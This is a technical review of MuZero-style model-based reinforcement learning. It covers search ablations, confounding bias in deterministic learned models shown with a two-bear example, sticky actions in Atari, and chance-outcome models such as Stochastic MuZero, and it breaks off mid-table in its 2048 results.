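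Guei and colleagues compared the values predicted from unrolled states with those predicted from h's encodings of the same positions, both singly and averaged over 15 or 30 steps. In the board games, the average tree depth is 15 with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000. In Go, the averaged error was much lower than the error of single values, so overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests a steady bias in one direction, but the error stayed bounded over episodes of hundreds of steps.

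They also show that a search with noisy values still converges on the best action if the average error goes to zero. That condition is an assumption based on the measurements, so the argument explains how averaging could lead the search to the best action but doesn't prove that it will. The measurements also miss any mistake that f makes for both real and imagined states, because their reference is the value that f gives to a real observation.

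### Removing or enlarging the search

If g were a poor simulator, its errors should do more damage as the search gets deeper. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this in Go. They trained MuZero and AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, which takes about 0.1 seconds, then gave them up to 10 seconds per move. Even with about a hundred times the search used in training, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searches with the true rules.

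On Atari, where the gains stop at about 100 simulations, much longer searches lowered the average score slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the model is less accurate on Atari than in Go. Guei and colleagues found a sharper decline in their own Breakout and Ms. Pacman agents, which got worse after some thousands of simulations, while their Go and Gomoku agents kept getting stronger. Their networks had two or three residual blocks, compared with 16 in the original system, which may explain the sharper decline.

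#### What the search is used for

These experiments varied the search only after training. MuZero uses search to produce the policy targets, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks. Three were simulated robots or pendulums (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid), and the others were the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a small version of Pacman called Minipacman, Sokoban, and 9 × 9 Go against an amateur-level program. When they turned off search for the targets, the agent looked only one step ahead, and when they turned it off for acting, the agent sampled from the prior. They trained ten agents per setting on most tasks. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero. None of the three versions used search in the final test.

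| Task | Search for both | Search for data | Search for targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 100.3 | 109.4 | 91.9 |
| Minipacman | 96.8 | 104.9 | 67.6 |
| Cheetah | 94.8 | 75.7 | 88.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5 | 57.7 | 46.0 |
| Sokoban | 88.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Humanoid | 87.7 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 9 × 9 Go | 55.5 | 34.5 | 48.8 |
| Acrobot | 32.6 | 27.7 | −0.1 |
| Median | 90.3 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

A version that never looked more than one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training, through better targets and better data. The median agent lost less than 10 points when it played its final games from the prior alone, but the losses were larger in Go and Acrobot. In Go, the agent won 72% of its games with search and 40% without. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a double pendulum upright and is rarely rewarded, its score fell from 620 to 203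 without search.

Agents trained with a search tree limited to two steps reached reasonable strength even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but they clearly hurt performance in Minipacman, where the ghosts move partly at random.

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move on the seven tasks other than Go. With 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget, although Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly. Replacing g with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points. In Ms. Pacman it more than doubled the score, but part of this gain came from hidden information. The ghosts are edible for a limited time, and an agent that sees only four frames can't tell when that time will end. The simulator keeps track of the time left, so a search that uses it could benefit from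 information that no model based on the screen could predict.

Hamrick et al. found only a small gain from the simulator, whereas He et al. found the true simulator far better than the learned model. The results differ because He et al. removed the value network, so their search depended on g for every reward up to the horizon. Hamrick et al. kept it, and a good value network estimates the rewards that come after the first few steps. A better model could therefore add little to a trained agent's play on most of their tasks.

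### Changing the task after training

A strict test of a learned model is to change one thing in the environment and see whether the agent works out the consequences. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test in an environment with two exits at opposite ends. Exit T1 gives a reward of 4 and exit T2 gives 2, so from most places the best policy is to go to T1. After the agent has learned this, the reward at T1 drops to 1, but the agent at first explores only the area around T1, which a one-way passage separates from the rest. It then starts from the middle. An agent that plans with an accurate model should head for T2 immediately. The LoCA regret measures how much training an agent needs before it does so.

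In a small grid world, a program that learned a table of transitions and rewards and then planned thoroughly had a regret of 0, even when it learned its model slowly. Two methods without a model, Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), had regrets of about 39,500 and 14,900 training steps. A program with the same kind of table that made only one value update per step had a regret of about 1,700, so a good model also needs good planning.

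On a Mountain Car task with a second exit, MuZero did better than Sarsa(λ) but fell short of ideal model-based behaviour. The value network f is a plausible cause. If a search from the middle of the valley stops before reaching T1, the exit whose reward changed, it relies on f to estimate the remaining return, and that estimate reflects the old reward until training corrects it.

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the regret. Zero regret shows that a method adapts and positive regret shows that it does not, but techniques unrelated to a model, such as better representations, can also reduce the retraining needed. MuZero's lead over Sarsa(λ) is therefore weak evidence that its model was responsible.

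### A simulator or a richer representation?

He and colleagues suggest that MuZero succeeds more because its model gives it a more powerful representation of values and policies than methods such as deep Q-learning have than because the model can simulate new behaviour. On this reading, g acts like extra network layers, and unrolling it in training improves what h and f learn. This fits the finding that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go with fewer residual blocks per node, for which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that each application of g may deepen the network's understanding of the position. The offline agents that looked no more than one step ahead also scored far higher after a five-step training unroll than after none.

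The strongest evidence that MuZero's model works as a simulator comes from board games. In Go, MuZero plays as well as a search using the true rules, even with a hundred times the search budget used in training, so its model must stay useful far beyond five steps. The decoded Go and Gomoku games also support this reading. But the Go test kept the policy prior, so it shows only that the model is accurate along lines of play the agent already considers plausible, not what would happen if the search had to judge moves the agent never plays. He and colleagues found failures in that situation, though in other games.

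The two readings therefore differ only when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then tested them in new ones. Searching with the learned model improved the score very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which the score dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, but the agents still scored well below agents trained on the new mazes, because even a perfect model could not make up for a prior and a value network that did not fit those mazes.

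A few test runs that take little compute can locate the problem in a particular agent. The agent plays with the prior alone, with its normal number of simulations, and with ten times as many. If the score hardly changes, as in Hero, the policy has already learned most of what the search can find, and search at play time wastes computing power. If the score falls with the larger budget and a simulator is available for testing, one can run the same search with the simulator in place of g. If the score then recovers, the fault is probably in g. If it still falls, the fault is probably in f, and a more accurate model would not fix it.

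## Why a deterministic model misleads search when outcomes are random

Chance played little part in most of the tests so far. When outcomes are random, MuZero's model can be systematically wrong even with unlimited data and the lowest possible training loss. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game of at most two decisions. The agent can stay at home, for a reward of 0.6, or go to the forest. There it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, sees which one it is, and either hugs it or runs away. The reward for hugging is 1 with the teddy and −0.5 with the grizzly, and the reward for running is 0.

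The best an agent can do in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home.

### What the model learns from an agent that looks first

MuZero's predictions depend only on the history up to the root and the actions after it. When g applies "forest" to the starting state, it produces one latent state, the same for both bears. The next action is "hug", and the target for the predicted reward comes from recorded games in which the agent went to the forest and hugged. But the agent chose to hug after seeing the bear, so most of those games contain a teddy. The model learns the average

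E[r | forest, hug] = Σ P(b) π(hug | b) r(b, hug) / Σ P(b) π(hug | b)

where both sums run over the two bears b, P(b) is the probability of meeting each one, and π is the behaviour policy. For an agent that hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.425 and the denominator is 0.5. The model therefore predicts 0.85 for "forest, hug". It predicts 0 for "forest, run".

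The numerator is also the true value of this agent's visit to the forest. The prediction function f learns this value for the latent state after "forest" because its training for that state uses every forest game, whatever the agent did next.

All three numbers are correct averages of the data, and they are consistent with one another, since the agent hugs half the time and 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. The model is accurate for the behaviour policy and goes wrong only when the search changes how often the agent hugs, but search is meant to change the agent's choices. The value of hugging whichever bear appears is the average over both bears, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, while the model predicts 0.85.

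Statisticians call this confounding. The bear influences both the action and the reward, but the model receives only the action. In a medical example from Rezende and colleagues, a model learns from hospital records that leaving the hospital makes people healthier.

The error reaches the root quickly. The first simulation that tries the forest backs up 0.425, which is correct and below the 0.6 for staying at home. If the next simulation there continues with "hug", it backs up 0.85. This raises the forest's average to (0.425 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.6375, so the search prefers it to home. One visit to "run" lowers the average, but four visits in total to "hug" bring it back to 0.6375. The agent then goes to the forest and earns 0.425 on average instead of 0.6. Training also pulls the prior towards the forest.

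Further play corrects most overestimates but not this one, because in new games the agent still looks at the bear before it hugs. The recorded hugs therefore still yield 0.85 on average, which matches the prediction.

The model's error grows as the agent plays better. If the agent makes the right choice with probability p whichever bear it meets, the model predicts 1.5p − 0.5 for "forest, hug", twice the true value of the agent's visit.

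| Probability of the right choice | True value of the visit | Prediction for "forest, hug" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| 0.7 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.4125 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

An agent that chooses at random gets the correct prediction of 0.25, because its actions carry no information about the bear. An agent that usually hugs the wrong bear gets a prediction that is too low. Ordinary amounts of exploration barely reduce the error. If a perfect agent acts at random in a fraction ε of its decisions, the prediction is 1 − 0.75ε, or 0.9925 for ε = 0.01. More than half of its actions would have to be random before the prediction fell below the 0.6 for staying at home.

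### Plans that cannot react

Training on data from an agent that ignores the bear would remove the confounding, and the model would then correctly predict 0.25 for "forest, hug" and 0 for "forest, run". But the forest is worth 0.5 to an agent that looks at the bear before acting. Rezende and colleagues also point out that, in a complex environment, an agent that ignores its observations would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states.

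This second fault comes from the shape of the tree. Below "forest" there is a branch for each action but none for each bear, so every path is an open-loop plan, a fixed sequence of actions. Earning 0.5 takes a closed-loop plan, in which the later action depends on what the agent sees on the way. The difference lies in the order of averaging and choosing:

closed-loop value = Σ P(b) max r(b, a) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

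open-loop value = max Σ P(b) r(b, a) = max(0.25, 0) = 0.25

Each maximum is over the actions a, and each sum is over the bears b. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) proves in a general setting that the closed-loop value is never the lower of the two, since an agent can always ignore what it observes.

Confounding makes the model overestimate the forest's value when the training data come from a good agent, while open-loop planning underestimates it. When staying at home is worth 0.6, open-loop planning does no harm, because its estimate of 0.25 for the forest and the true value of 0.5 are both lower. If staying at home were worth 0.4, the forest would be the right choice, and an open-loop planner without confounding would stay at home and lose 0.1. The confounded model would send the agent to the forest, but only because its error happened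 to favor the right choice.

MuZero is open-loop only in the part of its search tree below the first random event. It runs a new search after every observation, so it can choose well once it meets the bear. The value of 0.425 after "forest" also comes from games in which the agent reacted to what it observed. But the new search comes too late to help it choose between forest and home.

The bear model's value one step ahead is correct, so determinism alone is not the problem. Voelcker and colleagues proved a one-step guarantee for deterministic models, but it does not cover the second step, where the model receives an action that the agent chose after seeing the first step's outcome.

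The advantage of open-loop search is its smaller tree. With two actions and two random outcomes per step, there are 1,024 action sequences of length 10, but more than a million sequences of actions and outcomes. According to *Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning in Large POMDPs using Thompson Sampling* (2019), open-loop planning generally converges to worse plans in random environments but is competitive when computing time or memory is limited.

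#### The same bias without a tree

Methods that learn the value of a whole action sequence directly have the same problem. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, measure it by how far the states in the recordings differ from those that blindly replaying the recorded actions would produce. In the bear game, the agent's recorded hugs involve a teddy 90% of the time, while a blind hug would involve one 50% of the time, so the two distributions differ by 0.4.

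They also prove a bound on the resulting value error, and show that some environments reach it. With rewards between 0 and 1, sequences of five actions and MuZero's discount of 0.997, the highest possible value is 333. If the distributions differ by at most 0.01, the bound still allows an error of about 134. That is a worst case, and the error should be far smaller in most environments.

A small difference on average does not guarantee a good policy either. An action sequence that is rare in the data and succeeded by luck can look better than one that succeeds reliably. Li and colleagues guarantee a near-optimal policy only if the difference is small for every recorded sequence. In their algorithm, the value function evaluates long sequences, but the policy chooses only the first few actions before observing again, much as MuZero searches again after each step.

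Some planners fail in another way because their model is trained with squared error to predict the next latent state. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of an agent crossing ice, which may get across or fall. The model predicts the mean of the two futures, which matches neither and doesn't show a fall. The paper's planner, CoLaP, leaves the model unchanged and scores a plan by the expected time to reach the goal over all possible outcomes. It had the highest average success rate on nine tasks with irreversible outcomes. MuZero's original loss doesn't train the model to predict the mean latent state, but a consistency loss with squared distance does.

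### Telling the model what the agent intended

Rezende and colleagues remove the confounding by giving the model the agent's intended action z as well as its executed action a. The agent chooses z from its policy after seeing the observation, then executes it, except that with a small probability ε it executes a random action instead. Once z is known, a depends only on a random draw unrelated to the bear, so the difference in reward between executing "hug" and executing "run" is a real effect of the action.

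The model also learns the probability of each intention. For the agent that intends to hug 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, it learns the following:

| Intended action | Probability | Chance that the bear is a teddy | Reward if the agent hugs | Reward if it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| run | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

The search now has a chance node after "forest", where the model draws an intention, followed by a node where the search picks the action to execute. Following the intention is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425, which is below 0.6. Hugging regardless of the intention is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25. Both values are correct. The search can even improve on a bad agent. If the agent always intends to hug grizzlies and run from teddies, a plan that does the opposite is worth 0.5.

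The intention therefore reduces both faults, because it lets the plan depend on the bear through what the agent would have done on seeing it. But the plan can use only differences that already affect the agent's behaviour. If the agent ignores the bear, its intention carries no information about it, and the search values the forest at 0.25. Searching from inside the forest can still improve the agent, which makes the intentions in the next round of data more informative.

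The repair adds little computation. There are only as many possible intentions as actions, however complicated the screen is, and the policy prior can also serve as the model of intentions because it is already trained to match what the agent means to do. Rezende and colleagues back up the value of an unexpanded outcome directly, so chance nodes add no network evaluations per simulation.

The repair needs some exploration, because the model can learn the effect of hugging against the agent's intention only from games in which that happened. With two actions and ε = 0.01, it happens at most once in 200 forest visits. MuZero's own exploration noise works inside the search, so the repair also requires a separate step that sometimes replaces the chosen action.

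Other quantities can replace the intended action, as long as what the agent sees affects its action only through them. The full set of action probabilities carries more information about the situation, and the agent's whole internal state carries the most, but the model then has to predict a much larger object at each chance node.

### Experiments with and without the repair

The first experiments used the exact probabilities of the game, so they show what perfectly trained models would do. Rezende and colleagues drew 500 random behaviour policies for a version of the game without the option to stay at home. The repaired model's value for the game was never below the behaviour policy's true value, and the agent could always achieve it. The model conditioned only on actions overestimated the value by more as the policy improved. With the option to stay at home, the repaired model's value was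 always 0.6, whatever policy had produced the data.

They then trained networks and searched with expectimax, which tries every action and averages over the chance outcomes. A search of depth three is enough for this game because it covers one decision, one chance event and a second decision. Only the model given just the actions failed, and the agent using it consistently chose the forest. This happened only at depth three or more, because a shallower search uses the value after "forest", which is correct.

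A third test on the game used no tree search. The data came from an agent that went to the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. Rezende and colleagues trained a new policy entirely on model-generated games. Over 50 runs, the policy from the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6, while the model predicted more than 0.6. With the corrected model, the policy earned 0.6 and the prediction was accurate. In any agent, a gap between the value that search expects and the return that the agent collects is a useful warning sign, although errors in f or g can also cause it.

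MiniPacman is a larger test, with two ghosts at the start and more in later levels, and each ghost moves with probability one half. All models learned from games played by the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration could not affect the comparison. Each search used 50 simulations, and training unrolled the model for five steps, as in MuZero on Atari. Search earned visibly less reward with the uncorrected model than with the corrected one, under both expectimax and Monte Carlo tree search. With the corrected model, Monte Carlo tree search found a policy much better than the pretrained one. The fixed data made the test harder than ordinary MuZero training, because no agent could try the actions its search proposed.

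In the last experiment, the models predicted images of a three-dimensional T-shaped maze where food appears at random at one of the two ends. A trained agent sees where the food is and walks to it. Starting from frames that did not yet show the food, the uncorrected model tended to predict food wherever the imagined agent went. The repaired model, which used the action probabilities as its extra input, predicted food about half the time. But later in training the policy became almost deterministic, and the repaired model became too optimistic as well. Rezende and colleagues conclude that exploration has to continue throughout training.

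Confounding can affect scores in other agents too. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of one agent whose behaviour policies used different information, including one that used the full history. This small change shifted the interquartile mean of the results by about 10%.

### Why MuZero suffers less than the example suggests

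MuZero-style search did surprisingly well in these random environments even with the uncorrected model. Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees on the bear game and found four reasons for this.

1. The value after "forest" is correct. Because 0.425 is below 0.6, the search is reluctant to return to the forest, and it has to return at least once before it can find the misleading 0.85.

2. The policy prior can steer the search away from "hug". If teddies appear only 45% of the time, the 90% agent runs more often than it hugs, so the second visit to the forest goes to "run" and backs up 0. The forest's average then drops to 0.19, and it takes at least four visits to "hug" to lift it above 0.6. If teddies appear 55% of the time, "hug" has the higher prior and two visits are enough. Rezende and colleagues used this second setting for their test of tree search.

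3. The tree averages its values. With few simulations, the correct first value still has a large weight in the average. This protection weakens as the search grows: if one visit backs up 0.425 and nine back up 0.85, the average is 0.81.

4. Chance nodes make the tree wider and therefore shallower, so more of its estimates come from the correct value near the root. This helps even the uncorrected model, which ignores the outcomes, but Rezende and colleagues advise against combining the two.

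All four work best when the search is small or shallow, so a larger search budget can make a MuZero agent worse in a random environment. This would fit Hamrick and colleagues' finding that deeper trees hurt performance in Minipacman, although they did not test this explanation.

### Why Atari hides the problem

In a deterministic environment that the agent observes fully, the current state and the agent's actions determine everything that follows. No unseen event can influence both the action and the reward, and a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a plan that reacts to what happens. Atari games come close to this. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) explains that the emulator nearly always starts a game in the same state, and that the same actions then lead to the same outcome.

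A program called the Brute exploits the determinism of Atari games by remembering the sequences of actions it has tried and repeating the best one, with occasional random changes. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of its time in 45 of 55 games. To counter such memorization, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* introduced sticky actions, which means that at every frame the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The scores below are averages after 50 million frames.

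| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The original MuZero evaluation started each game with a random number of idle frames. This is a weaker safeguard because it changes the starting state but leaves the rest of the game deterministic, and programs like the Brute still do well.

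MuZero scores about as well with sticky actions as without them on average. In 2021 its developers trained it with sticky actions for 200 million frames per game and got a median of 693% of the human score, against 742% without them, and a mean of 2,188%, against 2,184%. Scores in some games changed far more. With sticky actions, the score fell from 961,927 to 8,945 in Chopper Command and from 13,012 to 1,517 in Amidar, but rose from 0 to 2,369 in Enduro. A version with an improved network, also trained with sticky actions, scored no better in Chopper Command and Amidar, so these games may reward exact timing. But the program had changed in other ways between the runs, so the cause of the differences is unclear.

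Sticky actions are also a mild kind of randomness. MuZero chooses an action every four frames, and a new action starts on average a third of a frame late. The emulator ignores it for all four frames only once in 256 times. Such a delay seldom changes which action is best next, whereas the bear changes it completely. A good score with sticky actions therefore shows that an agent doesn't depend on a memorized sequence, but not that its search can handle a random event the agent has to react to.

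Atari games are not perfectly predictable from the screen. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) points out that they look random to a model that sees only the last four frames, for example when the type of a new opponent depends on the game's internal memory. MuZero sees 32 frames, which reveal more, but its predictions can still be wrong when they depend on a fixed fact that never appears on the screen.

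Agents can also get strong Atari results with very little of the tree search in which the bias arises. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's score on the 57 games with an agent that acts directly from its policy network and uses a model like MuZero's only to look one step ahead during training. In the bear game, looking one step ahead gives the correct value of 0.425, so this kind of lookahead would keep the agent at home.

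The newer results on small data budgets add no evidence on this point. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, notes that the Atari 100k benchmark has no sticky actions and that adding them may make its games significantly harder. EfficientZero's scores on that benchmark therefore come from almost deterministic games. With sticky actions, BBF still roughly matched DQN using one five-hundredth of the data, but it doesn't use search, so this result doesn't show how random outcomes affect search.

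## Adding chance outcomes to the learned model

Rezende and colleagues' fix needs a record of what the agent intended before each action, which recordings made by other people or programs rarely contain. A more direct way to let a plan react is to give the model a label for what the environment did, and let the tree branch on that label as well as on the agent's actions. The bear game would then have one branch for the teddy and one for the grizzly, and the search would correctly value the forest at 0.5.

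In a game with known dice, a programmer could label the chance outcomes by hand, but an agent without the rules has to learn from its observations how many outcomes are possible and how likely each one is.

### Learning a code for each event

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, learned the labels with a vector-quantized autoencoder. An encoder network takes the recorded states and actions up to and including the state at step t + 1 and outputs a vector. The program replaces this vector with the closest entry in a list of vectors called the codebook, and the index of that entry is the code. A decoder network reconstructs the state at step t + 1 from the code and the earlier states and actions. Since the decoder already has the past, the code is useful only for what the past doesn't determine.

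Choosing the closest entry is a discontinuous operation, so it has no useful gradient. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, passes the gradient back as if the encoder's output had not been replaced by that entry. A second term in the loss, the commitment cost, pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen entry so that the replacement changes it only slightly.

In a second stage of training, a transition model learns from sequences of alternating actions and codes. After a state, it predicts a policy prior over actions, and after an action, a probability for each code. It also predicts rewards and values at both points.

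The search tree then has two kinds of node. Where the agent moves, the search uses pUCT as MuZero does. Where the environment moves, it picks the code k with the highest

Q̂(k) + P(k) · U(k)

where P(k) is the predicted probability of the code and U(k) is the factor from pUCT that shrinks as k collects visits. Q̂ expresses an assumption about the environment. It is 0 if the environment is neutral, the average return Q if it is cooperative, and −Q if it is an adversary that prefers whatever is worst for the agent.

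In the neutral case, the rule picks the code with the highest P(k) / (N(k) + 1), where N(k) counts earlier visits. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten picks give exactly 5, 3 and 2 visits. Ten independent random draws would give those counts only about 8.5% of the time. Ozair and colleagues found that the rule worked better than random draws.

### Chess as a game for one player

MuZero normally plans over both sides' moves in chess. The main test instead made the opponent part of the environment. The agent saw only its own moves and the positions where it was to move, so the same move could lead to many different next positions, depending on the opponent's reply.

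All the agents learned from the same fixed set of about 3.5 million human games. The MuZero baseline had the same basic network design as the new model. Each agent played 200 games against each opponent, half of them as White. The main opponent was the chess program Stockfish 10 at skill level 15, with 15 seconds per move.

Single-player MuZero did far worse than two-player MuZero, a drop that Ozair and colleagues call catastrophic, and giving it more simulations made it even worse. This fits the bias described in the previous section. In recorded games, a player delivers a particular checkmate mostly after the opponent has blundered into it, so a model that receives only the player's own moves can predict that the mating move will work after almost any reply by the opponent. A longer search has more chances to find a line that depends on such a blunder.

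The agent that planned over its own moves and codes, with adversarial chance nodes, was as strong as two-player MuZero. The two also won at similar rates when they played each other. With 200 games per pairing, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could not have detected a small difference.

The new model's extra stage of training might have given it an advantage, so Ozair and colleagues trained the MuZero baselines for 600,000 steps instead of 200,000. The two-player version improved slightly. With 1,200 simulations per move, the single-player version's win rate fell against all five levels of Stockfish they tried, so neither more training nor more search made up for the lack of chance outcomes in its model.

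Agents with neutral chance nodes were weaker than those with adversarial ones and did not seem to benefit from extra simulations. The codes' probabilities came from human players of widely varying strength, so the search planned against an average human even though the opponent was Stockfish. Part of the success in chess therefore depended on knowing in advance that the environment was adversarial. In a dice game, the adversarial setting would make an agent expect the worst roll every time.

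The chess model used two codebooks, so each code was a pair of entries. The paper lists 128 entries per codebook in its main text and 64 in its appendix. Either size allows thousands of pairs, far more than the few dozen replies available in most chess positions.

Ozair and colleagues also tried a second variant of the agent that replaced its own later moves with codes too, so only the first move of a plan was a real chess move. It reached the same strength with adversarial nodes. This could help where the number of possible actions is huge. They also proposed codes that each cover several steps, but left them for future work.

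A further test measured prediction without search in DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional maze with apples in random places. Each model generated 1,000 continuations from the first 16 frames of an episode and was scored by the error of the continuation closest to what happened. A deterministic network did much worse than the models with random variables because it predicted the mean of the possible futures. The code-based model needed 32 codes per step, each from a codebook of 512 entries, which allows 2²⁸⁸ combinations. A search tree that branched on these combinations would almost never visit the same outcome twice, so the test is weak evidence about planning in scenes this rich.

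### Stochastic MuZero: splitting each step in two

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) combined chance codes with MuZero's training from its own play. The resulting algorithm, Stochastic MuZero, is meant for environments that are random, partly hidden, or so complicated that they look random to an agent with limited capacity.

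Stochastic MuZero divides each step at the afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted but before the environment has responded. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. In 2048, a puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid, the player reaches the afterstate by sliding all the numbered tiles in one direction, which merges equal neighbours. The game then adds a 2 or a 4 on a random empty cell. The move to the afterstate is deterministic, so all the randomness is in the second half of the step.

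The model has five functions, where MuZero has three:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

asᵏ = gₐ(sᵏ, aᵏ⁺¹)

ρᵏ, qᵏ = fₐ(asᵏ)

sᵏ⁺¹, rᵏ⁺¹ = g(asᵏ, cᵏ⁺¹)

The functions h and f do the same work as in MuZero. The afterstate dynamics function gₐ takes a latent state and an action and returns a latent afterstate, asᵏ. The afterstate prediction function fₐ returns ρᵏ, a probability for each chance code, and qᵏ, the expected return from taking that action in that state. The dynamics function g now takes the afterstate and a chance code c, and returns the reward and the next latent state. (Schrittwieser's 2022 post about the paper writes φ and ψ for gₐ and fₐ.)

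In 2048 the reward for a merge depends only on the player's move, but the model predicts it after the chance code. This does no harm, because g also takes the afterstate as input and can learn a reward that doesn't depend on the code.

### Where the chance codes come from

During training, a sixth network, the encoder, takes the observation that actually followed and outputs a vector y of 32 numbers. The fixed codebook contains the 32 vectors that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the entry closest to y is the one whose 1 is in the position of y's largest number. If y is 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 followed by zeros, the code is number 2.

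Training unrolls the model for five steps, as in MuZero, and feeds g the codes that the encoder produced from the recorded game. To MuZero's usual loss it adds a chance loss:

Σ ℓ(zₜ₊ₖ, qᵏ) + Σ ℓ(cₜ₊ₖ₊₁, ρᵏ) + β Σ ‖cₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − yₜ₊ₖ₊₁‖²

All three sums run from k = 0 to K − 1, and β weights the third. The first sum trains the afterstate's value on the same target z as the value of the state before it. The second is a cross-entropy that trains fₐ to predict the code, and the third is the commitment cost. In the example, if fₐ gave code 2 a probability of 0.25, the second sum would contribute −log 0.25 = 1.39, and the third would contribute β × (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.14β.

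The model has no decoder. Errors in the reward, value and policy predictions after the chance event flow back through g and the code to train the encoder. Training therefore encourages the encoder to distinguish two events only if the distinction improves those predictions.

The search has no next observation for the encoder to read, so it never calls the encoder. It draws codes from ρ.

Mononofu's pseudocode can mislead an implementer in three ways. It omits the commitment cost. It has no rule for unrolls that run past the end of a game, where there is no observation left to encode. It also discounts twice per real step, once from the next state to the afterstate and again from the afterstate to the previous state. The extra discount has no effect with the supplied backgammon settings (γ = 1) and little effect with those for 2048 (γ = 0.999), but it would distort the values in an environment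 with a smaller γ.

### A backup through a chance node

Decision nodes and chance nodes alternate down the tree, and the root is always a decision node. The search picks an action with pUCT at each decision node and draws a code with probabilities ρ at each chance node. Each simulation still adds one node, which can be of either kind.

Suppose the search is considering one move and γ = 0.9. For the afterstate, fₐ gives a value of 4.0 and assigns probability 0.7 to a favourable code and 0.3 to an unfavourable one.

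The first simulation to choose the move adds the chance node and backs up the value of 4.0.

The second draws the favourable code, for which g predicts a reward of 1 and f predicts a value of 5.0 for the new state. The chance node therefore receives 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5.

The third draws the unfavourable code, with a reward of 0 and a value of 1.0, so the chance node receives 0.9.

The fourth simulation draws the favourable code again. The resulting state is already in the tree, so the search picks an action there with pUCT and adds the afterstate it leads to, whose value is 6.0. The chance node receives 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4. The discount applies only once because the afterstate's value already represents the return from the decision before it. With the double discount in the pseudocode, the chance node would receive 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6.0 = 5.86.

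| Simulation | Code drawn | Return at the chance node | Visits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4.0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 2 | favourable | 5.5 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 3 | unfavourable | 0.9 | 3 | 3.47 |
| 4 | favourable | 6.4 | 4 | 4.20 |

pUCT uses the average of 4.20 as the value of this move one level up. The state after the favourable code has an average of 5.5, so weighting the two outcomes by their exact probabilities gives the move a value of 0.7 × (1 + 0.9 × 5.5) + 0.3 × 0.9 = 4.435. The search average gets closer to such a weighted value as visits accumulate. If the search had used ordinary pUCT at the chance node, it would have kept returning to the favourable code, as though the player could choose the outcome, and the estimate would have drifted towards 6.

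### Results in 2048, backgammon and Go

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) reports that Stochastic MuZero averaged about 510,000 points in the game. HyperAI, a site that collects benchmark results, lists rounded averages of 300,000 for MuZero and 500,000 for AlphaZero with a perfect simulator. MuZero's deterministic model therefore lowered its score by roughly two fifths, while Stochastic MuZero had no measurable loss from learning the model of chance.

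Antonoglou and colleagues describe their results as matching or exceeding the state of the art, but in 2048 this depends on how much search one allows the rivals. The strongest learning programs for 2048 score a position by adding up entries from lookup tables, one entry for each of several groups of cells, and they search with the true rules. Guei gives scores for a range of budgets:

| Program | Rules of 2048 | Average score |
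|---|---|---|
| MuZero | learned, deterministic | about 300,000 |
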